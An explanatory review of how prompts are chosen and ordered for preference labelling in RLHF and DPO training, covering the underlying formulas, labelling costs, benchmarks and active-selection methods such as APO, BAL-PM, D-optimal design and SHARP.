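# Choosing and ordering the prompts that receive preference labels in language-model training

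## How prompts become preference labels, and why some must be chosen

A preference label is a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. A prompt is the user's request or the conversation so far, and a response is a text that a model produces in reply. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train a model to continue text, then tune it on many thousands of these labels so that its answers come closer to what people want. This tuning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback now often comes from another model.

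Labels cost money and prompts are plentiful, so developers label only some of their prompts. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) write that people usually label a smaller set picked from a very large set of prompts with responses, and that in practice this set is picked "without too much care".

### From prompt to label

A prompt such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" starts in the candidate pool, the stock of prompts that nobody has labelled yet. After a developer picks it, the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over possible responses) produces two responses. One might say that air scatters blue light more than red, and the other that the sky mirrors the sea. An annotator reads both and chooses the first. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make a preference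 pair.

The responses need not come from the policy, the model being trained. A response is on-policy if the policy wrote it and off-policy if another model did. In *AIR*, a study of how preference datasets are built, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used four of each for every prompt. Off-policy responses are convenient because anyone can reuse a public dataset, but the comparisons may be between texts that the policy would hardly ever write.

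The label can then be used to train a reward model, which scores any response in place of the annotator while the policy trains on further prompts. Alternatively, direct preference optimization (DPO) can use the label to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

### The formulas behind a label

Both routes usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

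P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is a score for response y to prompt x. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. If the scattering answer scores 2 and the mirror answer scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will prefer the scattering answer about 73 times in 100.

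Training a reward model means adjusting r so that the observed labels become likely. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the label favors the scattering answer and 1.31 if it favors the mirror answer, so a surprising label moves the scores more. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A label therefore gives information about two responses to the same prompt, but none about how one prompt compares with another.

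DPO exploits exactly this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the expected reward while keeping the policy π close to a reference model π₀, normally the model as it stood before preference training. A number β sets how strongly the aim penalises drift from π₀. The policy that best meets this aim has a known form:

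π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the DPO loss for one pair:

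L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. At the start, π and π₀ are the same model, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the scattering answer and halved that of the mirror answer, the logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693. The difference inside σ, after scaling by β, is then 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

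A gradient step on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues treat β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as an implicit reward and show that each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(implicit reward of y⁻ minus implicit reward of y⁺). Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 once the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and it is 0.95 if the chosen response's is 3 lower. Two labels that may have cost the same can therefore have very different weights in training, which is a basic reason to expect the choice of prompts to matter. However, nobody knows a pair's weight before it is labeled, and a pair that keeps a high weight may simply have a wrong label.

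### Prompts, responses and labels as separate choices

Anyone collecting preference data must decide which prompts to use, which responses to compare, and which labels to trust. He et al. argue that earlier work did not separate these decisions, so a gain credited to better labels might have come from an unnoticed change in the prompts. To avoid this, they varied one component while holding the other two fixed.

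The labelling savings reported in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) are evidence about choosing responses, not prompts, because its pipeline labels every prompt it receives. The pipeline works through the prompts in batches. For each prompt, 30 models each write a response, and a reward model predicts every response's score and how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule then picks two responses, a judge model compares them, and the new labels update the reward model before the next batch. One such cycle of sampling, labelling and retraining is called a round. Melikidze and colleagues leave the selection of prompts to future work.

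The way responses are chosen also affects how many must be judged for each prompt. In their comparison, which has 30 responses per prompt, picking a pair at random requires judging two responses, and the recipe of the UltraFeedback dataset requires judging four. Finding the best and worst responses requires judging all 30. One rule requires no judging, because the large model's response is assumed to be better than the small model's.

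### Where the prompts come from

Many prompts come from the logs of real users. *WildChat* (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected 1 million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, holds 3.2 million conversations after toxic ones were removed, but many of them repeat each other. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact duplicates, conversations already in the first release and everything not in English, which left 1,016,665 conversations. A filter for near-repeats, based on shared runs of seven words, then cut these to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge late spikes in the same data to programs that sent one template over and over, for tasks such as translation. If prompts were drawn at random from such a log, many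 of the labels would go to the same few requests.

Other prompts come from paid writers. According to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), the annotators for Meta's Llama 2 wrote a prompt, chose between two responses to it, and rated how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Models also write prompts, often when instructed to imagine a particular kind of user.

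Large projects mix all of these. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 2,152,112 prompts for its Instruct model's supervised tuning, in which the model imitates finished answers, and 259,922 for DPO. WildChat supplied 302,406 of the supervised prompts and 30,248 of the DPO prompts. The team had decided early on to cap WildChat at 35% of the preference mix, and wrote in a footnote that anyone who had read its prompts for a month would do the same.

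### Who gives the labels, and at what price

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026), a human preference label costs about $1 to more than $10, and one from a model costs under a cent. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives $0.50 to $1 per example for human annotation, using a 2021 estimate, and 0.1 to 1 cent for model annotation. At Lambert's prices, labeling each of the 247,830 filtered WildChat conversations once would cost about $250,000 to $2.5 million or more with human labels and less than $2,500 with model labels.

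Models now do much of the labelling. In Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline, the judge scores each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. He and colleagues found that a judge model gave more useful labels when it scored responses singly than when it compared two at once. The resulting policies averaged 43.5 and 41.5 respectively across five benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, concludes that model labels can match human ones on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. It also warns that a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the policy learns, so many systems keep some human supervision.

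People and models can also share the labeling. *RLTHF* (2025) had GPT-4o label everything, then collected human labels for a targeted 6% of HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant dialogues, and 7% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. On the dialogues, GPT-4o's labels alone produced a win rate of 49.2%, and human labels alone produced 55.7%. The targeted mixture beat both. It also beat a mixture with the same number of human labels placed at random, so the choice of which examples people labeled mattered. A few targeted human labels can outdo a full set because human labels also contain mistakes.

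Prompts must be chosen even when a model's label costs less than a cent, partly because the label is no longer the main expense. Melikidze and colleagues name the computation needed to get responses from many models for each prompt as a substantial cost of their pipeline. More preference data can also make a model worse. The *Olmo 3* team built preference pairs without a judge, taking the chosen response from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small one. Scores on two benchmarks rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which adding pairs either made no difference or lowered the scores, while a mathematics benchmark was still improving. The team therefore fixed a data budget and searched for the best mix of prompts within it.

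### Selection before labelling and filtering after it

Selection before labelling means choosing prompts, or pairs of responses, before their labels are known, which avoids the cost of labelling the rest. Filtering after labelling means discarding items that already have labels. It may improve the training data and shorten training, but the discarded labels have already been paid for.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, filtered both prompts and response pairs. They had their own model and GPT-4 answer each prompt, scored the two answers with an existing reward model, and dropped the prompt if GPT-4's lead was small, on the grounds that their model could already handle it. This removed about 10% of prompts. GPT-4 then rated the candidate responses from 1 to 5, and they removed pairs with equal or extremely different ratings,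 which made up nearly 60% of the pairs. People then labelled the remaining pairs, and nearly half of those proved unsuitable for training. Of every 100 candidates, people labelled about 36, and about 18 were used for training.

A reward model trained on the roughly 30,000 pairs that survived human review was slightly more accurate than one trained on the roughly 54,000 pairs from the previous step, by 0.8 points at the smaller model size and 1.0 at the larger. The annotators reviewed the labels as well as removing pairs, so filtering alone may not explain the gain.

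Some published methods need judgments of the responses before they can choose which prompts to label. He et al. select prompts by reward spread, which is how widely a judge's scores differ among five responses, so each prompt needs five scores before it can be rejected. That may not matter if the judge is a cheap model, but if people had to provide the scores, the method would save no labelling. Good results from filtering an already labelled dataset don't establish that a method can make the same choices without the labels.

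Selection methods also differ in timing. Scheid and colleagues choose the whole set at once, because waiting for annotators' answers before picking the next pair is impractical. Melikidze and colleagues work in rounds, which lets early labels guide later choices but requires retraining between batches.

### How experiments score the result

Most experiments on prompt selection train a policy on the chosen data and report its score on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday instructions and measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the tested model's response to one GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the AlpacaEval win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality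 Benchmarks*, drew from 200,000 that visitors had typed into the comparison website Chatbot Arena. Its judge compares each response with a baseline model's in both orders.

AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for length because the judge tends to prefer long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its uncorrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and set the length term to zero. With this correction, the same two requests gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. Verbosity alone can therefore raise an uncorrected win rate substantially, and preference training tends to make answers longer.

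Length-controlled scores rank models almost the same way as human voters on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.98. That figure comes from 38 models, many of them far apart in quality. Experiments on prompt selection compare versions of a single model that differ only in their training data, so the gaps are smaller and noise matters more. Arena, which runs the voting website, has objected when critics treated a gain on Arena-Hard as a gain with its voters. When GPT models both label the training data and judge the results, some of the improvement may reflect preferences shared by the labeller and the judge.

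## Choosing prompts by what the reward model does not yet know

A label is informative if the reward model makes fewer mistakes after training on it. Nobody can know this in advance, because the annotator may choose either response, so informativeness has to be an average over both outcomes. If E(D) is the error of a reward model trained on the labels D, the informativeness of labelling a prompt with responses y₁ and y₂ is

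I = E(D) − [p · E(D, y₁ preferred) + (1 − p) · E(D, y₂ preferred)]

where p is the probability that the annotator prefers y₁. Computing this directly would mean retraining the reward model twice for every candidate and then measuring its error against labels that nobody has collected. Practical methods replace the error with something cheaper, usually a measure of uncertainty. The trouble is that a label removes only one kind of uncertainty, and the cheap measures often pick up other kinds.

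### Uncertainty that a label can remove

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more labels would remove. Disagreement between annotators would remain after any number of labels. Variation among the policy's responses is a separate matter again, since it concerns what the policy writes and not what people prefer. (Preference variance, or PVar, which the next section covers, depends on both.)

For the prompt "Suggest a name for a grey cat", the policy may offer Ash, Misty and Earl Grey, and annotators will disagree about which is best. A reward model trained on many such comparisons correctly predicts that each name in a pair has a near 50% chance of being preferred, and another label will hardly change that prediction. For "What is the capital of Australia?", the policy nearly always answers Canberra, annotators agree, and the reward model already scores right answers above wrong ones.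 For "Translate this COBOL payroll routine into Rust", experts could agree on which of two translations works, but the reward model has been trained on few similar comparisons. The policy may write very different programs for this prompt, or repeat one mistake every time.

| Prompt | Annotators | Policy's responses | Reward model | Value of another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name for a cat | Split | Varied | Correctly near 50% | Low |
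| Capital of Australia | Agree | Nearly identical | Correctly confident | Low |
| COBOL to Rust | Experts agree | Varied or identical | Little evidence | High |

One way to isolate epistemic uncertainty is to compare several reward models that all fit the existing labels. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) scores a candidate by the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Entropy here is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. If four models all predict 0.5 for the cat names, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If all four predict 0.98 for Canberra, it is 0.14 − 0.14 = 0. If two predict 0.95 for the first COBOL translation and two predict 0.05, the average prediction is 0.5, the same as for the cat names, but the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

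This matters because annotators often disagree. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) puts agreement between annotators at 60–75%. If every pair were equally contentious, 70% agreement would mean that about 82% of annotators choose the more popular response and 18% the other, so much of the uncertainty in preference data cannot be removed.

Epistemic uncertainty is also harder to estimate than to define. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used an ensemble of reward models and picked the comparisons on which their predicted probabilities varied most. This method can miss errors that all the models share. It gave no significant improvement on real human labels. On synthetic data, where the experimenters knew the noise exactly, the estimated epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with the ensemble's error, even in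 the best case, though the correlation was stronger in larger ensembles.

### Why random prompts can leave a lasting gap

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) make the most direct theoretical case for choosing prompts. They prove that a learner who draws prompts uniformly at random can end up with a policy that is badly wrong on some prompt, however it chooses the responses.

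The proof assumes that a known function φ(x, y) turns each prompt x and response y into a list of numbers, called features, such as the activations just before a language model's last layer. The true reward is linear in these features, r(x, y) = θ\* · φ(x, y), with unknown weights θ\*, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. There are N prompts and a budget for T labels, with T much smaller than N. For each prompt, the policy picks the response with the highest reward under the weights estimated from those labels. Its suboptimality gap is the largest difference, across all prompts, between the true reward of the best response and that of the response it picks.

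In their example, every prompt has a better and a worse response, and z is the difference between the features of the two. All prompts but one have z = (1, 0), and the remaining one has z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are θ\* = α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response scores α/2 higher on every prompt.

The chance that T random draws all miss the odd prompt is (1 − 1/N)^T. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes an annotator choose the better response with probability 1 − 1/N, so the chance that all T labels favor the better response is also (1 − 1/N)^T. Both happen with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98% for 10,000 prompts and 100 labels.

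The learner now has 100 copies of the same comparison with the same result. Among weight vectors no longer than θ\*, (α, 0) makes these labels most likely, and it relies entirely on the first feature. It gives the right answer on every ordinary prompt. On the odd prompt it predicts a difference of −α/2, so the policy picks the worse response and loses α/2, or about 9.2 with these numbers. More ordinary prompts won't correct this error. Correcting it requires drawing the odd prompt, which takes 10,000 random draws on average.

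Das and colleagues propose an algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), that measures how well the existing labels pin down each candidate comparison:

b = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ σ′(zₛ · θ̂) zₛ zₛᵀ

The sum runs over the labels collected so far, θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, and λI is a small constant term that keeps H invertible. Each label enlarges H in the direction of its z, which lowers b for every comparison pointing the same way. For each prompt, APO finds the pair of responses with the largest b, and it then labels the pair with the largest b across all prompts. In the example, one label on an ordinary prompt lowers b for all the ordinary prompts. The odd prompt then has the highest b, so it gets the second label.

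Under the same linear assumption, APO's guaranteed gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. The guarantee also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, so it may be weak when annotators almost all agree, as they do in the example.

The theorem shows that bad pools exist, but not that real pools look like this one, in which 9,999 prompts are interchangeable. Its measure of failure is also severe, since the example counts as a failure even though its loss averaged over all the prompts is below 0.001. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to the measure for another reason. A reward model that identifies the best of three responses has a gap of zero even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order.

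Das and colleagues also tested a batch version of APO. In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset positively, and a sentiment classifier labelled pairs chosen from a pool of 5,000. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Policies trained with APO's 10% beat policies trained with the random 40% in 60% of comparisons.

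They found the same 60:40 result for dialogue, using Gemma-2B and the HH-RLHF data, when both reward models had 2,000 labels. However, they had built the pool of pairs to be unfavourable to random choice. They sorted the original pairs by the reward difference between the two responses and built a training set of 8,000 in which 4,500 (56%) were near ties, compared with about 43% in the original collection. Both experiments scored prompts together with existing responses, so they don't separate the benefit of choosing prompts from that of choosing pairs.

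The batch version saves computation by replacing H with a matrix built from features alone. If the features stay fixed, the labels don't affect which pairs come next, so one could compute the whole order before collecting any labels. Scheid and colleagues propose a similar one-shot design. They also assume a linear reward, and they compute what share of the labels each pair should get so that the chosen pairs cover the feature space as informatively as possible. They prove an upper bound on the loss at the worst prompt and a lower bound that matches it up to constants and logarithmic factors, so there is little room for a method with a better worst case under these assumptions.

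### Which uncertainty is worth reducing

APO tries to reduce all uncertainty about reward differences, which Zhao and Jun argue wastes labels when the aim is to know which response is better. Suppose the reward model puts one difference between 1 and 5, and another between −0.3 and 0.5. The first interval is five times as wide, but the winner is already clear because the whole interval is above zero. The second interval includes zero, so either response could be better. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the width of each interval by the size of the difference, which directs labels towards near ties. On real preference datasets and synthetic data, their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing ones.

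Their argument depends on how errors are counted. Near ties deserve the most labels if every wrongly ordered pair counts equally, but they matter least if errors are weighted by the reward they lose, because the two responses are almost equally good. The theory also assumes that no pair is exactly tied. Two cat names that divide people evenly violate that assumption, and a method that collected labels until it found a winner would never stop for that pair.

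A compromise comes from Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about a model's unknown weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model. Each labelled pair contributes

p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins and z is again the difference in features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so a one-sided comparison contributes about a fifth as much. Shen and colleagues compare one-sided pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The factor z zᵀ favors pairs whose responses differ in many ways.

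Their method, called D-optimal design, picks the batch that maximizes the determinant of the summed contributions. When the sum includes past labels, adding one pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀ F⁻¹ z, where F is the information already collected. The term zᵀ F⁻¹ z is essentially the square of APO's b. An evenly split question of taste has a high p(1 − p), but the product falls as labels on similar questions accumulate, so the method would eventually choose other questions.

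Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, with responses from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. In every round, they drew 500 prompts at random from 40,000 training prompts with ten responses each, let each method choose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from them, and retrained a small reward model. An existing reward model supplied the labels. They tested the new reward model on 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each, measuring how well it ranked the responses and how good its top choice was. Over five repetitions, both versions of the D-optimal method, with and without past labels in the sum, gave better and more stable results than the alternatives. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best.

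They also allowed comparisons across prompts, in which the labeller decides whether one answer suits its prompt better than another answer suits a different prompt. This made nearly every method more efficient, but training has to use a separate reward model, because Z(x) no longer cancels in the DPO loss when the prompts differ. The benefit could be smaller with human annotators. A reward model can compare any two answers by their scores, whereas a person might struggle to say whether a poem suits its prompt better than a proof suits another.

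### Uncertain prompts that resemble each other

Labels for a batch of highly uncertain prompts can still add little information if the prompts are nearly the same, since the first label may remove most of the uncertainty about the rest. Preference datasets often repeat prompts. The Reddit TL;DR pool in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* has about 92,000 pairs of summaries but about 14,000 distinct posts, or six to seven pairs per post. On this pool, plain BALD did no better than random selection.

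The remedy in that work, called BAL-PM, adds a second term to BALD's epistemic uncertainty score. This term is the entropy of the chosen prompts in feature space, which is higher when they are more spread out. A prompt far from everything already chosen raises the entropy, while another copy of a familiar post does not. Because the term depends on the prompt alone, it selects prompts directly. It also partly compensates for unreliable uncertainty estimates in large models. The method resembles selecting for topic coverage, but its purpose is to avoid labels that the reward model could have predicted.

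BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit TL;DR and 68% fewer on CNN/DM, a dataset of news articles and summaries. This comparison measures how well a reward model predicts human preferences, and a policy trained with that reward model might not improve by as much. Both datasets also contain only summarisation, where a pool has many similar prompts and random selection wastes many labels. BAL-PM can also give a nonsense prompt a high score just because it lies far from all the others.

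### Scores taken from the policy

Training separate reward models just to measure uncertainty takes a lot of compute. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, use the policy instead. They first rank prompts by predictive entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. To estimate it, they sample eight responses to each prompt and average the negative logarithms of their probabilities. They keep the top prompts, generate two responses to each, and rank these pairs by the gap between the implicit rewards that DPO assigns to the two responses. GPT-4 then labels the pairs with the largest gaps.

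On Reddit TL;DR, one round of this procedure ranked 8,192 prompts by entropy, kept 2,048, and labelled 128. Training then restarted from the original model on all the labels collected so far.

Predictive entropy measures variation among responses, so it would rank the cat-naming prompt highly no matter how many labels the pool contained for it. It also tends to be higher for prompts that call for long answers, because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response. The reward gap instead measures how strongly the policy's implicit reward favors one response over the other. Muldrew and colleagues look for cases in which it strongly favors the wrong response, because DPO gives those the largest weight in training.

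They tested each ranking alone and both together, using models with about 800 million parameters and nine repetitions. The table gives win rates in percent against the initial model's reviews for IMDb and against human-written summaries for TL;DR.

| Task and labels | Random | Entropy | Reward gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| IMDb, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| TL;DR, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

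The standard errors are mostly about one point or less. Ranking prompts by entropy did about as well as picking them at random, and nearly all of the improvement came from the reward gap, which requires two responses to each prompt. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone. The methods did not clearly differ after the first 128 labels, which is unsurprising because every implicit reward is zero before training.

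Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, also choose pairs by their likely effect on DPO training, but without guessing which response will win. A pair can produce either of two gradients, depending on the label. If p is the implicit probability that the first response wins, the gradient's size is proportional to 1 − p when it does win and to p when it loses. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare returns with risk, divides the mean of these two sizes by their standard deviation. With both labels treated as equally likely, the mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is |2p − 1|/2, so the score is

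1 / |2p − 1|

This score equals 10 when p is 0.55 and about 1.1 when p is 0.95. The method, called SHARP, therefore picks the pairs whose implicit rewards are closest together. A variant called W-SHARP uses p as the probability of each label. Its score is 2√(p(1 − p)) / |2p − 1|, which ranks pairs in the same order as SHARP's score. Belakaria and colleagues found that the two variants performed alike and suggested that prior information about the label may not be needed. The simpler explanation is that both variants select the same pairs when given the same policy and batch.

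Their experiments used GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF and on SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts with replies. They labelled the top 64 pairs from each batch of 384 and then took one training step, repeating this up to a total of 28,672 labelled pairs. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the datasets, and SHARP's win rate was up to 5% higher than that of ordinary DPO.

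SHARP's order is the reverse of the reward-gap order that Muldrew and colleagues recommend, yet both groups report an improvement over random selection. Muldrew and colleagues generated new responses every round, while Belakaria and colleagues used pairs already in the datasets, so both results may be right. Still, neither order can be a general rule about which pairs are informative. SHARP selects pairs with nearly equal rewards, whether the cause is missing evidence or a real difference in taste, and it misses pairs that are ranked wrongly by a wide margin. Selecting for a large reward gap finds those mistakes, but it also picks pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Shen and colleagues tested eight methods, including reward-model versions of both rules, and D-optimal design outperformed both.

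### Random selection with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the entropy-then-gap method with more recent models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. It used 10,000 examples from each of its datasets, which covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The current policy wrote new responses throughout training, and several reward models and models from the GPT-5 family labelled them. With the same labelling budget, active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, even with GPT-5 as the judge. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection.

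The comparison also shows that win rate alone is a poor guide. With a weak reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Active selection did help prevent such collapses in Gemma-2B. In the harmlessness experiments with one judge, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed and others did not. With active selection, it rose by an average of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

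Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models start out so capable, and their own responses are so varied, that almost any random sample contains enough to learn from, though they did not test this explanation directly. Their result is strong evidence against choosing prompts by predictive entropy, which had only barely beaten random selection in the original experiments. They tested just that one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters and two source datasets, so the result doesn't extend to BAL-PM or D-optimal design, which aim to avoid redundant labels.

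## Wide reward spread as a sign that a prompt can teach

A label can be useful because it improves the reward model or because it changes the policy. According to one popular argument, the policy learns most from prompts on which its own responses receive very different scores, because training makes its better responses more likely and its worse ones less likely. If every response to a prompt scores the same, there is nothing to compare, so labels and computation used on that prompt are wasted.

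How well a wide reward spread identifies useful prompts depends on the training method. A policy can also learn a great deal from a prompt on which every response is equally bad, if it has a way to learn that doesn't rely on differences in reward between those responses.

### When every response gets the same score

The argument is clearest in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer to a problem and gives it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each response:

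A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards do not change the policy.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G responses is all correct or all incorrect as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the policy's chance of answering correctly. With eight responses, this is 0.8% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9, and 92% when p is 0.99. The size of the gradient also has an upper limit proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when p is 0.5.

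*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case of no reward spread by training a small Qwen model only on 190 mathematics problems that it had got right in all of 512 attempts or wrong in all of them. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the updates. To avoid generating responses to such prompts, *LEEPS* (2026) selects prompts using only what is known before sampling.

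Reward models give graded scores, so exact ties are rare, and the effect of a near tie depends on the training method. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, an update is proportional to the difference between a response's reward and the average, so a near tie hardly moves the policy. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, so two responses scored 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, just as if they had scored 0 and 10. DPO's loss depends on which response won but not by how much. With either method, a near tie can therefore move the policy as far as a clear win. But the winner of a near tie is partly a matter of chance, so many of these updates will be noise.

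### Low spread when every response is bad

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a narrow spread limits the gradient for each prompt. If V(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x and s is the standard deviation of that reward across its responses, then

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lγ · s^(2/3)

Here L is the response length and γ measures how strongly the model's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The average reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so a prompt with uniformly bad responses has the same ceiling as one with uniformly good responses.

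Razin and colleagues found many prompts with almost no reward spread and poor average rewards in three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks. Reinforcement learning did little to improve the responses to these prompts. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding more varied output did not solve the problem.

Supervised training on good answers helped, because it does not depend on the policy producing them. On some datasets, a short supervised phase using 1% of the prompts was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. The policy could learn a lot from these prompts, but not by comparing its own responses. For preference data, the equivalent remedy is to include a response from a stronger model. Discarding every low-spread prompt would remove the tasks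 where the policy fails worst as well as those it has mastered.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the argument to RLHF with a learned reward model. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores given to the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the proportion of response pairs the model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. If a policy nearly always writes one of three responses, a reward model that scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 in the right order is perfectly accurate but barely separates them.

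Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward on any prompt to rise by a chosen amount. The minimum is proportional to 1/v^(1/3), where v is the initial policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting v by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum ten times as long. The minimum applies to both the reward model's scores and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is.

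The proof assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows the exact gradient continuously. Real training takes discrete steps, with gradients estimated from a few responses. The constant in the theorem also depends on the model's sensitivity to its parameters, which could in principle grow during training and offset low variance. Because v is an average over prompts, the theorem does not directly show which individual prompts to keep.

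To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with a strong reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for human preferences. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy pairs. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left every ranking unchanged.

The sixth reward model never misranked a pair, yet the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with the five weaker models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, one of the weaker models worked better than ArmoRM itself. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the weaker models and could fall.

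The shrunken scores also show that a prompt's reward spread depends on the reward model used to score the responses. The prompts and the policy's initial responses were the same as under ArmoRM, so the narrow spread came entirely from the scoring. Dropping those prompts would have been a mistake, because the fault was in the reward model.

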